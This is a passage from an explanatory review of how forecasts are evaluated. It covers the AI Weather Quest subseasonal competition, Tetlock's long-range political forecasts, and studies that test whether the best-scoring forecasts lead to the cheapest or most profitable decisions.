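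Li and Stechmann studied forecasts only up to nine days ahead, where slow influences matter less. In Buizza and Leutbecher's longer forecasts, each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon. Part of this gain comes from including earlier, easier days in the window. But the averages also had significantly more skill than forecasts of individual moments within the same window, so averaging must have removed some unpredictable variation.

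### The AI Weather Quest

In August 2025 ECMWF opened the AI Weather Quest, a year-long competition for AI forecasts three and four weeks ahead. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. Every Thursday, teams submit forecasts of the week's average near-surface temperature, average sea-level pressure and total precipitation for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. For each point on a global grid, they give probabilities for five classes, each covering a fifth of the historical record. Climatology therefore gives every class a 20% probability, and the RPSS measures the improvement on that forecast.

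Climatology is a harder baseline to beat than it may appear. Before the competition, ECMWF scored six weather services' physics-based models on a year of forecasts. Only Canada's model and ECMWF's own, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), consistently beat climatology. ECMWF verifies forecasts against its own reconstruction of the weather, which may favour systems built like its own.

Some of the other models lost partly because their ensembles were small. Forecasters usually turn an ensemble into probabilities by counting how many runs predict each outcome, as *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) does for the IFS, and small ensembles give noisy counts. When skill is close to zero, this noise lowers the RPSS by roughly one divided by the number of runs, or about 0.1 for 10 runs and 0.02 for 50. After adjusting for ensemble size, ECMWF found that the Korean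 and Japanese models also beat climatology for temperature and pressure, though most models still fell short for precipitation.

In the first two 13-week periods, from September 2025 to February 2026, 42 teams entered 74 models. Many did not submit every forecast, and only 13 models in the first period and 18 in the second qualified for a score over the full period and all variables (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026, *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*).

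Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, compared the best model from each of the ten leading teams by their average score over the three variables. Five beat climatology at both lead times in the first period, and seven did in the second. MicroDuet, from a team that included Microsoft and several universities, led at both lead times in both periods. It uses machine learning to correct the IFS's forecasts, and it was significantly better than the IFS for every variable at both lead times.

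Few other systems clearly beat the IFS, and those that did also used physics-based forecasts as an input. The best purely data-driven model and the best hybrid, which combined physics-based forecasts with past observations, had significant gains mainly for precipitation.

Correcting probabilities can help so much at this range because exaggerating a signal can cancel the benefit of detecting it. Suppose the true chance of an unusually warm week is 26%. A forecaster who notices the signal but gives 32% gets the same average Brier score as one who ignores it and gives 20%, since both are 6 points off. Likewise, a forecaster who shifts every probability twice as far from climatology as is justified will, on average, have an RPSS of zero. A model with a score of zero may therefore contain real information that a correction could recover.

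More models beat climatology as the year went on, and new entrants accounted for much of the increase. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) separates the models that took part in at least 80% of the weeks from the rest, and the number of these established models with positive skill stayed fairly stable. This supports a different explanation from the one Talib and colleagues suggested after the second period, which was that teams were improving their systems. More than 45 teams took part over the four periods, and correcting physics-based forecasts and combining several models continued to work well (ECMWF, 2026).

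The weather also affected the scores. Skill was especially high during recent heatwaves and during the El Niño–Southern Oscillation event then under way, a slow swing in tropical Pacific temperatures. Teams could also change their models between periods, according to ECMWF's *Competition Structure*. The four periods cover different seasons of a single year, so a better score in summer than in autumn could reflect easier weather, a better model or both.

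The live format also exposed practical problems that a test on stored data would miss. Some participants struggled to get data in time or to reproduce the official verification data. MicroDuet's team had to prepare forecasts at weekends because it received ECMWF's forecasts late.

### One model on past and future weather

ECMWF researchers entered a data-driven model and also tested it on past years, so the two sets of results can be compared. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) adapts a medium-range AI weather model trained with a version of CRPS. The new model moves forward 24 hours at a time instead of 6, so it feeds its output back in a quarter as often and accumulates less error. It also includes the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where changes can influence the surface for weeks.

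For the test on past years, Schloer and colleagues left 2007 to 2011 out of the training data. From the third week on, the model was about as skilful as the IFS for most variables, but notably worse for some tropical variables in weeks 5 and 6. Because the model had trained on years before and after the test period, it could have learned the climate trend across that period. The live forecasts for the Quest, which covered 29 weeks from mid-August 2025, did not have this advantage.

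The live results were similar. Averaged over the three variables, the version that Schloer and colleagues entered scored slightly better than the IFS, but the difference was within the margin of error. The IFS was better on temperature, the two were level on pressure, and the AI model was significantly better on precipitation in the third week. It was also significantly better on average than FuXi-S2S, an earlier AI model for this range. That ranking may not hold, since *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, written later in 2026, ranks FuXi-S2S first among the largely data-driven systems.

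Part of any narrow lead could come from ensemble size. Schloer and colleagues used 200 runs for their live forecasts, which reduces the counting penalty to about 0.005. This was feasible because each run uses about 1/200 as much energy as an IFS run.

Both tests contain few of the events that make weather predictable weeks ahead, and the live test lasted only six months. One such event is the sudden breakdown of the stratospheric winds around the winter pole, which often brings cold weather to northern Europe. Half of the AI model's runs from 13 January predicted the breakdown of January 2009, while none of the IFS's runs did. A 50% warning would have been much more useful than none, but the five test years contained only four such breakdowns, so Schloer and colleagues do not treat these cases as a reliable comparison.

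### Political change over 5 to 25 years

Many long-range political forecasts are hard to score because they are too vague. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists imprecise wording among the reasons studies of old forecasts teach us little. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided much of this problem by asking forecasters for the probability that defined events would happen by fixed dates. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead turned out.

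Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged whether each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with at least one test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change by secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues chose events that were rare but possible, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy. They counted people as experts if the topic was part of their professional work.

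The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column gives the score for always forecasting the actual frequency of change for that topic and period. This is a demanding baseline because no one could have known that frequency in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
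| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts' error at 25 years was still half that of the base rate. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. For non-experts, the figures were 52% and 13%. On borders, expertise made no difference, and both groups' skill relative to the base rate fell from roughly a third at 10 years to about a tenth at 25.

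Errors rise with the horizon partly because more changes happen over a longer period, which makes outcomes less certain. The fall in skill is better evidence that the forecasters knew less about more distant events, and skill fell much faster for borders than for nuclear weapons.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up, varies the probability above which a user would act and compares how many real changes each group's forecasts catch and how many false alarms they raise. Experts did better at every threshold for nuclear weapons, but for borders, which group did better depended on the threshold at some horizons.

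The evidence for nuclear expertise rests on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Because both groups forecast overlapping periods, these three countries produced ten of the positive outcomes in the table, five of them from Pakistan. Tetlock and colleagues' significance tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

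They did check how the results would have changed if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon, the experts' lead would have been slightly larger. But on a separate question, a nuclear war would have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the non-experts put it at 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better, but nobody can tell from one outcome which estimate was closer to the true risk.

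Another problem was that forecasters could answer only in multiples of 10%, and 65% of all their answers were zero. They could not report a probability of 1% or 5%, and for events this rare, the difference between the two may decide whether a government takes precautions.

Many forecasters also raised their probabilities too slowly as the horizon lengthened. If the risk is constant and an event has a 20% chance of happening within 5 years, it has a 36% chance within 10 years and 67% within 25. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower probabilities for longer horizons than this formula implies, though the nuclear experts came closest to it. The formula is only a benchmark, because political risk can rise and fall. Still, a planner with a 25-year project should not reuse a five-year probability.

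### Comparisons with point forecasts and records of use

Neither record allows a direct comparison with point forecasts of the same quantity. The Quest accepts only class probabilities, which do not determine an average temperature because the coldest and warmest classes have no outer limit. One could score a point forecast as a 100% probability for its class, but this would penalize it harshly. A team that put 100% on the middle class every week would have an expected RPSS of −0.5, even though "near normal" is a reasonable single guess when nothing else is known.

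For the political questions, the closest thing to a point forecast is "no change". Over 25 years it would have been right about nuclear status 88% of the time, but its Brier score of 0.12 is worse than the experts' 0.05. It would also have missed India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only cases in which a warning would have mattered.

A fairer test of weather forecasts would have each team submit an expected weekly temperature as well as probabilities, and would compare each kind of forecast with its own climatological baseline. If both kinds beat their baselines up to the same lead time, the change to weekly averages would explain the longer range of useful forecasts better than the change to probabilities.

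There is also no record of anyone using these forecasts to make a decision. Tetlock and colleagues collected answers anonymously for research. ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest* data page says that during the Quest's first year, ECMWF showed maps of the forecasts every week but released the data only after each 13-week period. Under the new rules, it will release forecasts as soon as submissions close, partly so that other institutions can try using them. Researchers can already apply the cost-loss model to each team's released forecasts and compare the costs.

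## Decision tests: does the best-scoring forecast lead to the best choice?

Few people record what they did with a forecast and what it cost them, so researchers simulate users' decisions. They apply the expected-cost rule to each forecast, using assumed costs, and add up what the chosen actions would have cost given what happened. Such a test can show whether probabilities serve a user better than a single number, and whether the forecast with the best score also saves the most money. Most published tests address only the second question, because they compare probabilistic forecasts with one another. Very few compare a point forecast with a distribution from the same model, on the same decision, at several horizons.

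### One weather model, with and without an ensemble

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It modifies Aardvark Weather, a neural network that turns raw satellite, station, ship and balloon measurements into a single forecast. The team added randomness at two points in the network and trained it further with a version of CRPS, so that it produces 49 forecasts instead of one.

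They then compared how well the two versions warned of extremes up to ten days ahead, for six variables including temperature, wind and pressure. An extreme was a value in the top or bottom tenth of the local record. They measured relative economic value for the users who benefit most from the forecasts, on a scale where climatology scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 1.

The ensemble had a higher value than the single forecast at every lead time, by between 0.17 and 0.31. The gap tended to widen because the single forecast lost value faster. By day 10, the single forecast's value was 0.07 and the ensemble's was 0.32. The ensemble also had the higher value at every lead time in forecasts for individual weather stations.

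The hourly meter from the theory sections behaves in much the same way. Suppose a user wants to protect against readings above 1 and has a cost-loss ratio of 16%, equal to the long-run frequency of such readings. The table gives the value of the best possible forecasts to this user, averaged over all starting readings.

| Hours ahead | Protect when the point forecast exceeds 1 | Protect when the probability exceeds 16% |
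|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Twelve hours ahead, the point forecast exceeds 1 only if the present reading is above 3.5. This happens in about one hour in 5,000, so a user who relies on the point forecast almost never gets a warning. The forecast probability of a high reading exceeds 16% whenever the present reading is above 0.14. A user who protects at those times is protected for 62% of the high readings but gets false alarms in 41% of the other hours.

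But the point forecast contains the same information as the probability. In this series, the 12-hour probability exceeds 16% exactly when the point forecast exceeds 0.04. A user who protected when the point forecast exceeded 0.04, instead of 1, would make the same decisions as a user with the probabilities, and could find that threshold from a record of past forecasts and outcomes. The gap in the table therefore comes from using the wrong threshold for the point forecast.

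Tests of economic value usually compare an ensemble used at its best threshold with a point forecast whose user has no choice of threshold. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which covers heavy rain two to six hours ahead, treats a single forecast as an ensemble with one member, which can only give a probability of 0% or 100%. For its four-member ensemble, the paper tries every attainable probability as the threshold for acting and reports the value at the best one. If Almeida and colleagues followed this convention, some of the gap they found would close if the user of the single forecast could also choose when to act.

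The extra training also reduced the forecast's error, so the two versions differ in accuracy as well as form. The root-mean-square error of the ensemble's mean was 8% lower than that of the original forecast on day 1 and 13.6% lower on day 10. A cleaner test would use the ensemble's own mean to make the same decision, with the best threshold for each user.

Older evidence suggests that for some variables, such as temperature, a good point forecast and a record of its errors may provide most of what an ensemble offers. *Comparing the ensemble mean and the ensemble standard deviation* measured how much each contributes to probabilistic temperature forecasts. The mean was about four times as useful as the spread at short lead times, 10 to 20 times at medium ones and roughly 100 times at the longest. The alternative to the ensemble's spread was a spread estimated from past errors, so the finding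 is not evidence against giving probabilities. The comparison used a statistical measure and did not count costs.

A study of solar radiation, *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015), found that a 20-member ensemble outperformed a randomly chosen one of its members at almost every lead time, and that the benefit tended to grow with lead time. This study, too, compared scores rather than decisions. A single random member is also a poor point forecast at long range, so the benefit would grow even if the ensemble's mean were just as useful as the whole ensemble.

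Ensembles also lose economic value as the horizon grows. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* reports that value fell with lead time for most of the forecasts compared, and that FGN retained its value best at 7 and 14 days.

### Frost, heat and wind power

Raeth and Ludwig ask whether a user should follow ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble or the ensemble from ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. Each has 50 runs up to 15 days ahead, and the test covers Europe in 2021.

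In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect a crop. Suppose the plants die at 0 °C and are safe at 3 °C. Without protection, the farmer might lose 6 units at 0 °C or below, 3 units at 1.5 °C and nothing at 3 °C or above. With protection, the farmer might waste 4 units at 3 °C or above, 2 units at 1.5 °C and nothing at 0 °C or below. The farmer should then protect whenever the expected damage without protection is more than 40% of the crop. Raeth and Ludwig varied the lethal temperature from −4 to 4 °C and the balance between the two penalties.

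The two models had similar CRPS values for temperature, with ArchesWeatherGen slightly worse at 7 and 10 days and nearly level at 15. At 15 days, farmers with hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, paid up to 15% less if they followed ArchesWeatherGen, while farmers with sensitive plants paid up to 11% more. Neither model was better for farmers in general, and CRPS did not show this difference between crops.

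In the heat task, which has the same structure, a public health agency decides whether to protect people at thresholds between 30 and 38 °C. Ten days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen cut costs by up to 9% at the high thresholds, although the two models again had similar CRPS values. It did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. At the highest thresholds, many places in central Europe never got hot enough for either model's forecasts to trigger protection, so the costs there were identical.

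In the third task, a wind-farm operator promises to deliver one of ten levels of power or switches the turbines off. A larger promise earns more, but the operator pays a penalty for any shortfall. The two models' costs differed only slightly. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this task uses the whole range of wind speeds, as CRPS does, while frost and heat protection depend on a narrow range of temperatures.

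The wind task also shows how a long horizon can hide differences between forecasts. That far ahead, the wind was so uncertain that switching off, at a small fixed cost, often had the lowest expected cost, especially when the penalties were high. If two forecasts both lead an operator to switch off, the operator's cost is the same, even if one forecast is much better.

The largest percentages in this study need some caution because they are the extremes from a grid of thresholds and penalties in a single year. One cold night affects many neighbouring grid points, so there are far fewer independent frosts than forecasts. Raeth and Ludwig also checked the IFS against ECMWF's operational analysis but ArchesWeatherGen against ECMWF's ERA5 reconstruction. If these two weather records put some nights on opposite sides of a crop's threshold, part of the difference in costs comes from the records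 rather than the forecasts.

### Server capacity and currencies

*Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (Redhead, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a bigger disagreement between scores and decisions. It simulates two users of 96-step forecasts from pretrained time-series models. A planner sets the capacity of a cloud computing service at each step and pays between 2.3 and 19 times as much for a missing unit as for a surplus one. An investor divides money among currencies, weighing the expected return against the variance. Four settings for each user and five repetitions gave 20 cases per task.

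In each case, Redhead and colleagues checked whether the model with the best score was the best one for the user. They also calculated the rank correlation between the score's ranking of the models and the user's, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Score | Cloud: best model picked | Cloud: rank correlation | Currencies: best model picked | Currencies: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0 of 20 | 0.15 | 0 of 20 | 0.55 |
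| Quantile loss | 20 of 20 | 0.78 | 0 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Variogram score | 20 of 20 | 0.92 | 0 of 20 | −0.26 |
| New score, adapted to each task | 20 of 20 | 0.42 | 16 of 20 | 0.85 |

Quantile loss is the cost of shortages and surpluses to someone who supplies each predicted quantile. The planner's cost has the same form, so it is unsurprising that quantile loss succeeded on the cloud task. The variogram score measures how well a forecast captures the differences between pairs of values. The new score excludes ordinary outcomes and compares only the forecast paths that matter most to the user.

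CRPS failed in all 40 cases, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems. In theory, CRPS is twice the quantile loss averaged over all quantiles, so the two scores should rank models almost identically. In the paper's results for the cloud data, the ratio of CRPS to quantile loss is between 2.1 and 2.2 for four of the six models but 3.1 for Chronos-2. Chronos-2 has by far the lowest quantile loss there and was probably the planner's best model. The researchers converted its quantile forecasts into samples, which may have raised its CRPS.

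For the sixth model, TimesFM, the ratio is 2 on every dataset, apart from rounding. A single-number forecast would give the same ratio, so Redhead and colleagues seem to have scored TimesFM as a point forecast.

The 20 cases are also far from independent, because they reuse the same data and models with different cost settings. If one model was best for the planner in all 20, the "0 of 20" result should count as a single miss.

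Chronos did best on the new score in the currency test, but Redhead and colleagues think this is probably because its training data included exchange rates. That advantage would not help a user choosing a model to forecast next year's rates. Exchange rates also behave much like random walks, so luck may decide which portfolio comes out ahead over 96 steps.

### Ranking models by profit

Some researchers rank forecasts by the profit they would have earned rather than by score. Schneider and colleagues used profits to check the scores themselves. They ran ten models for yes/no predictions and ten for quantities on five datasets each, drawing 100 different test sets. Most of the usual scores had little or no relation to the user's payoff when the decision was to pick the best few items from a list or to refer uncertain cases to an expert. Their own weighted scores did best, which is expected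 because they designed those scores around the same decisions used in the test.

Their wind-farm trial was harder, because the payoffs came from a real electricity market. The operator bids a day ahead, and only if the forecast is certain enough. As mentioned earlier, the weighted scores had a median rank correlation with profit of 0.16, compared with −0.16 for log loss, −0.24 for calibration error and 0.09 for squared error. A value of 0.16 means that the score and the profit rank two models in the same order 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Schneider and colleagues correctly call their scores the most stable, but in repeated trials the correlations still ranged from about −0.1 to 0.4. Squared error did better than log loss, even though it ignores the spread of a forecast and log loss depends on it.

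In two further trials, on credit approval and peer-to-peer lending, the weighted scores tracked the real payoffs more reliably.

Correlations like these are weak partly because profits and losses are a noisy measure of a forecast. Suppose a user of the hourly meter has a cost-loss ratio of 0.25 and decides 12 hours ahead whether to protect against readings above 1. With perfect probabilities, the user protects about one time in ten and saves an average of 0.005 of the avoidable loss per decision compared with someone who relies on climatology. The savings vary so much between decisions that it would take about 3,500 independent decisions, or nearly ten years at one a day, for the average to reach twice its standard error. With the Brier score, about 500 decisions could be enough to establish the same difference.

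A profit test can also favor the wrong forecast. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, examine a popular test in which a simulated trader uses a battery to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The trader uses the median forecast to pick the next day's cheapest and most expensive hours. The trader then offers to buy in the cheapest hour at up to, say, the 90% quantile of the predicted price, and to sell in the most expensive hour at no less than the 10% quantile. The trade goes ahead only if the market accepts both offers.

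Suppose the true prices in the two hours are independent and normally distributed, with means of €50 and €100 and a standard deviation of €10. If the forecast is exactly right, the market accepts each offer 90% of the time and both offers 81% of the time. Ignoring battery losses, the average profit is €43.70 per megawatt-hour. If the forecaster doubles the forecast's standard deviation, the offers become more generous, the market accepts both 99% of the time, and the profit rises to €49.80. The accurate forecast earns less because its limits block trades that would almost always have made money. Hirsch and Ziel prove that such distorted forecasts can do better on the test and confirm it in simulations. If the gap between the two prices is small and prices are volatile, widening the distribution can reduce profits.

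The test uses each hour's quantiles separately, so it also ignores that prices in different hours tend to rise and fall together. When they do, the market accepts both offers less often than the quantiles imply.

Hirsch and Ziel considered a more sophisticated trader who uses the full joint distribution, but profits still distinguished poorly between good and bad forecasts. A trader who cares only about average profit, and whose battery can charge fully in one hour, needs to know which hour will be cheapest and which will be most expensive. Expected prices are enough for that, so this trader has no use for a distribution. The trader earns the same from any forecast that puts the hours in the right order, even if every price in it is far too high. The same forecast may do badly for a battery that needs four hours to charge.

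Hirsch and Ziel simulated traders who do need distributions, because they maximise the average result over their worst days. The study compared seven forecasting models on German prices from the end of 2018 to 2023. The model with the best CRPS, 10.8, predicted the centre and spread of each hour's price together, and it earned the most for traders interested only in average profit. For traders concerned with the worst tenth or quarter of days, a simpler model that took its spread from past errors earned the most, despite its worse CRPS of 13.5.

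The simpler model badly underestimated risk. The trader's result should have fallen below the predicted 10% quantile on one day in ten, but did so on about one in three. For the best-scoring model, the rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points too high. Someone who followed the simpler model would have earned more by taking far more risk than intended, which total profit does not show. Hirsch and Ziel recommend using proper scores, checks on decision quality and profits together, and investigating when they disagree.

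### Forecasters who invest

In all these studies, a program turned the forecast into an action. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that left that step to people. In twelve rounds, held every four weeks from March 2022 until early 2023, teams submitted forecasts and an investment portfolio for the next four weeks. The assets were 50 large American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return would rank in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth and so on. The organisers scored the portfolios on their return adjusted for risk, and the prizes totalled $300,000.

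Makridakis and colleagues found no clear connection between how accurately teams forecast and how well they invested. On average, the teams with the best forecasts built relatively inefficient portfolios, and the teams with the best investments had less accurate forecasts. Among the top teams, forecasting ranks accounted for about 10% of the variation in investment ranks. Only 23% of teams beat the forecasting benchmark.

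Better probabilities can still be useful to investors, but the forecasts covered only part of what a portfolio depends on. Two shares might each have a 40% chance of finishing in the top fifth, but an investor deciding whether to hold both also needs to know how large the gains and losses might be and whether the shares tend to fall together. Makridakis and colleagues therefore stress the value of risk models in connecting forecasts to investments.

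The rules also didn't require teams to base their portfolios on their forecasts, so some may have treated the two as separate contests. Twelve rounds are very few for judging investment skill, since one lucky month can change a team's rank. The competition covered a single horizon, so it can't show whether the connection weakens at longer horizons.

### Invented costs and ideal users

Real cost functions are hard to find, and Raeth and Ludwig suggest that many are commercially or politically sensitive. Their own are plausible but may not match the decisions people face. Their frost penalties are equivalent to a cost-loss ratio, which is 0.4 in the example above and in the paper's charts of results by lead time. Richardson's real ratios for orchards were far lower, at 0.02 to 0.05, and a model good at estimating a 40% chance may be poor at estimating a 3% chance. Raeth and Ludwig point out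 that economists and insurers have methods for estimating cost functions from data such as crop yields, which would make later tests more realistic.

The simulated users are also better at using probabilities than most people. Raeth and Ludwig's farmers always trust the forecast and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. A real farmer might ignore a 30% chance of frost because frost is unlikely, even though protection is cheap. For the hourly meter 12 hours ahead, this mistake removes the advantage of the probabilities. The user with a ratio of 16% gets a value of 0.21 by acting whenever the chance exceeds 16%, but almost nothing by waiting until it exceeds 50%. The 50% rule gives the same decisions as comparing the point forecast with the threshold.

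Experiments with people are more encouraging than that example. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), whom Raeth and Ludwig cite, found that forecasts with uncertainty information improved people's weather-related decisions and reduced the harm done by forecast errors. Möhrlen and colleagues (2022) ran a decision experiment with uncertain wind power forecasts. Experiments like these test whether people can use a probability that a researcher gives them, not whether they would look for one or trust it after a false alarm. A user with a low cost-loss ratio should expect many false alarms. In the meter example, the user who acts correctly 12 hours ahead protects 44% of the time, and about 78% of those precautions are unnecessary.
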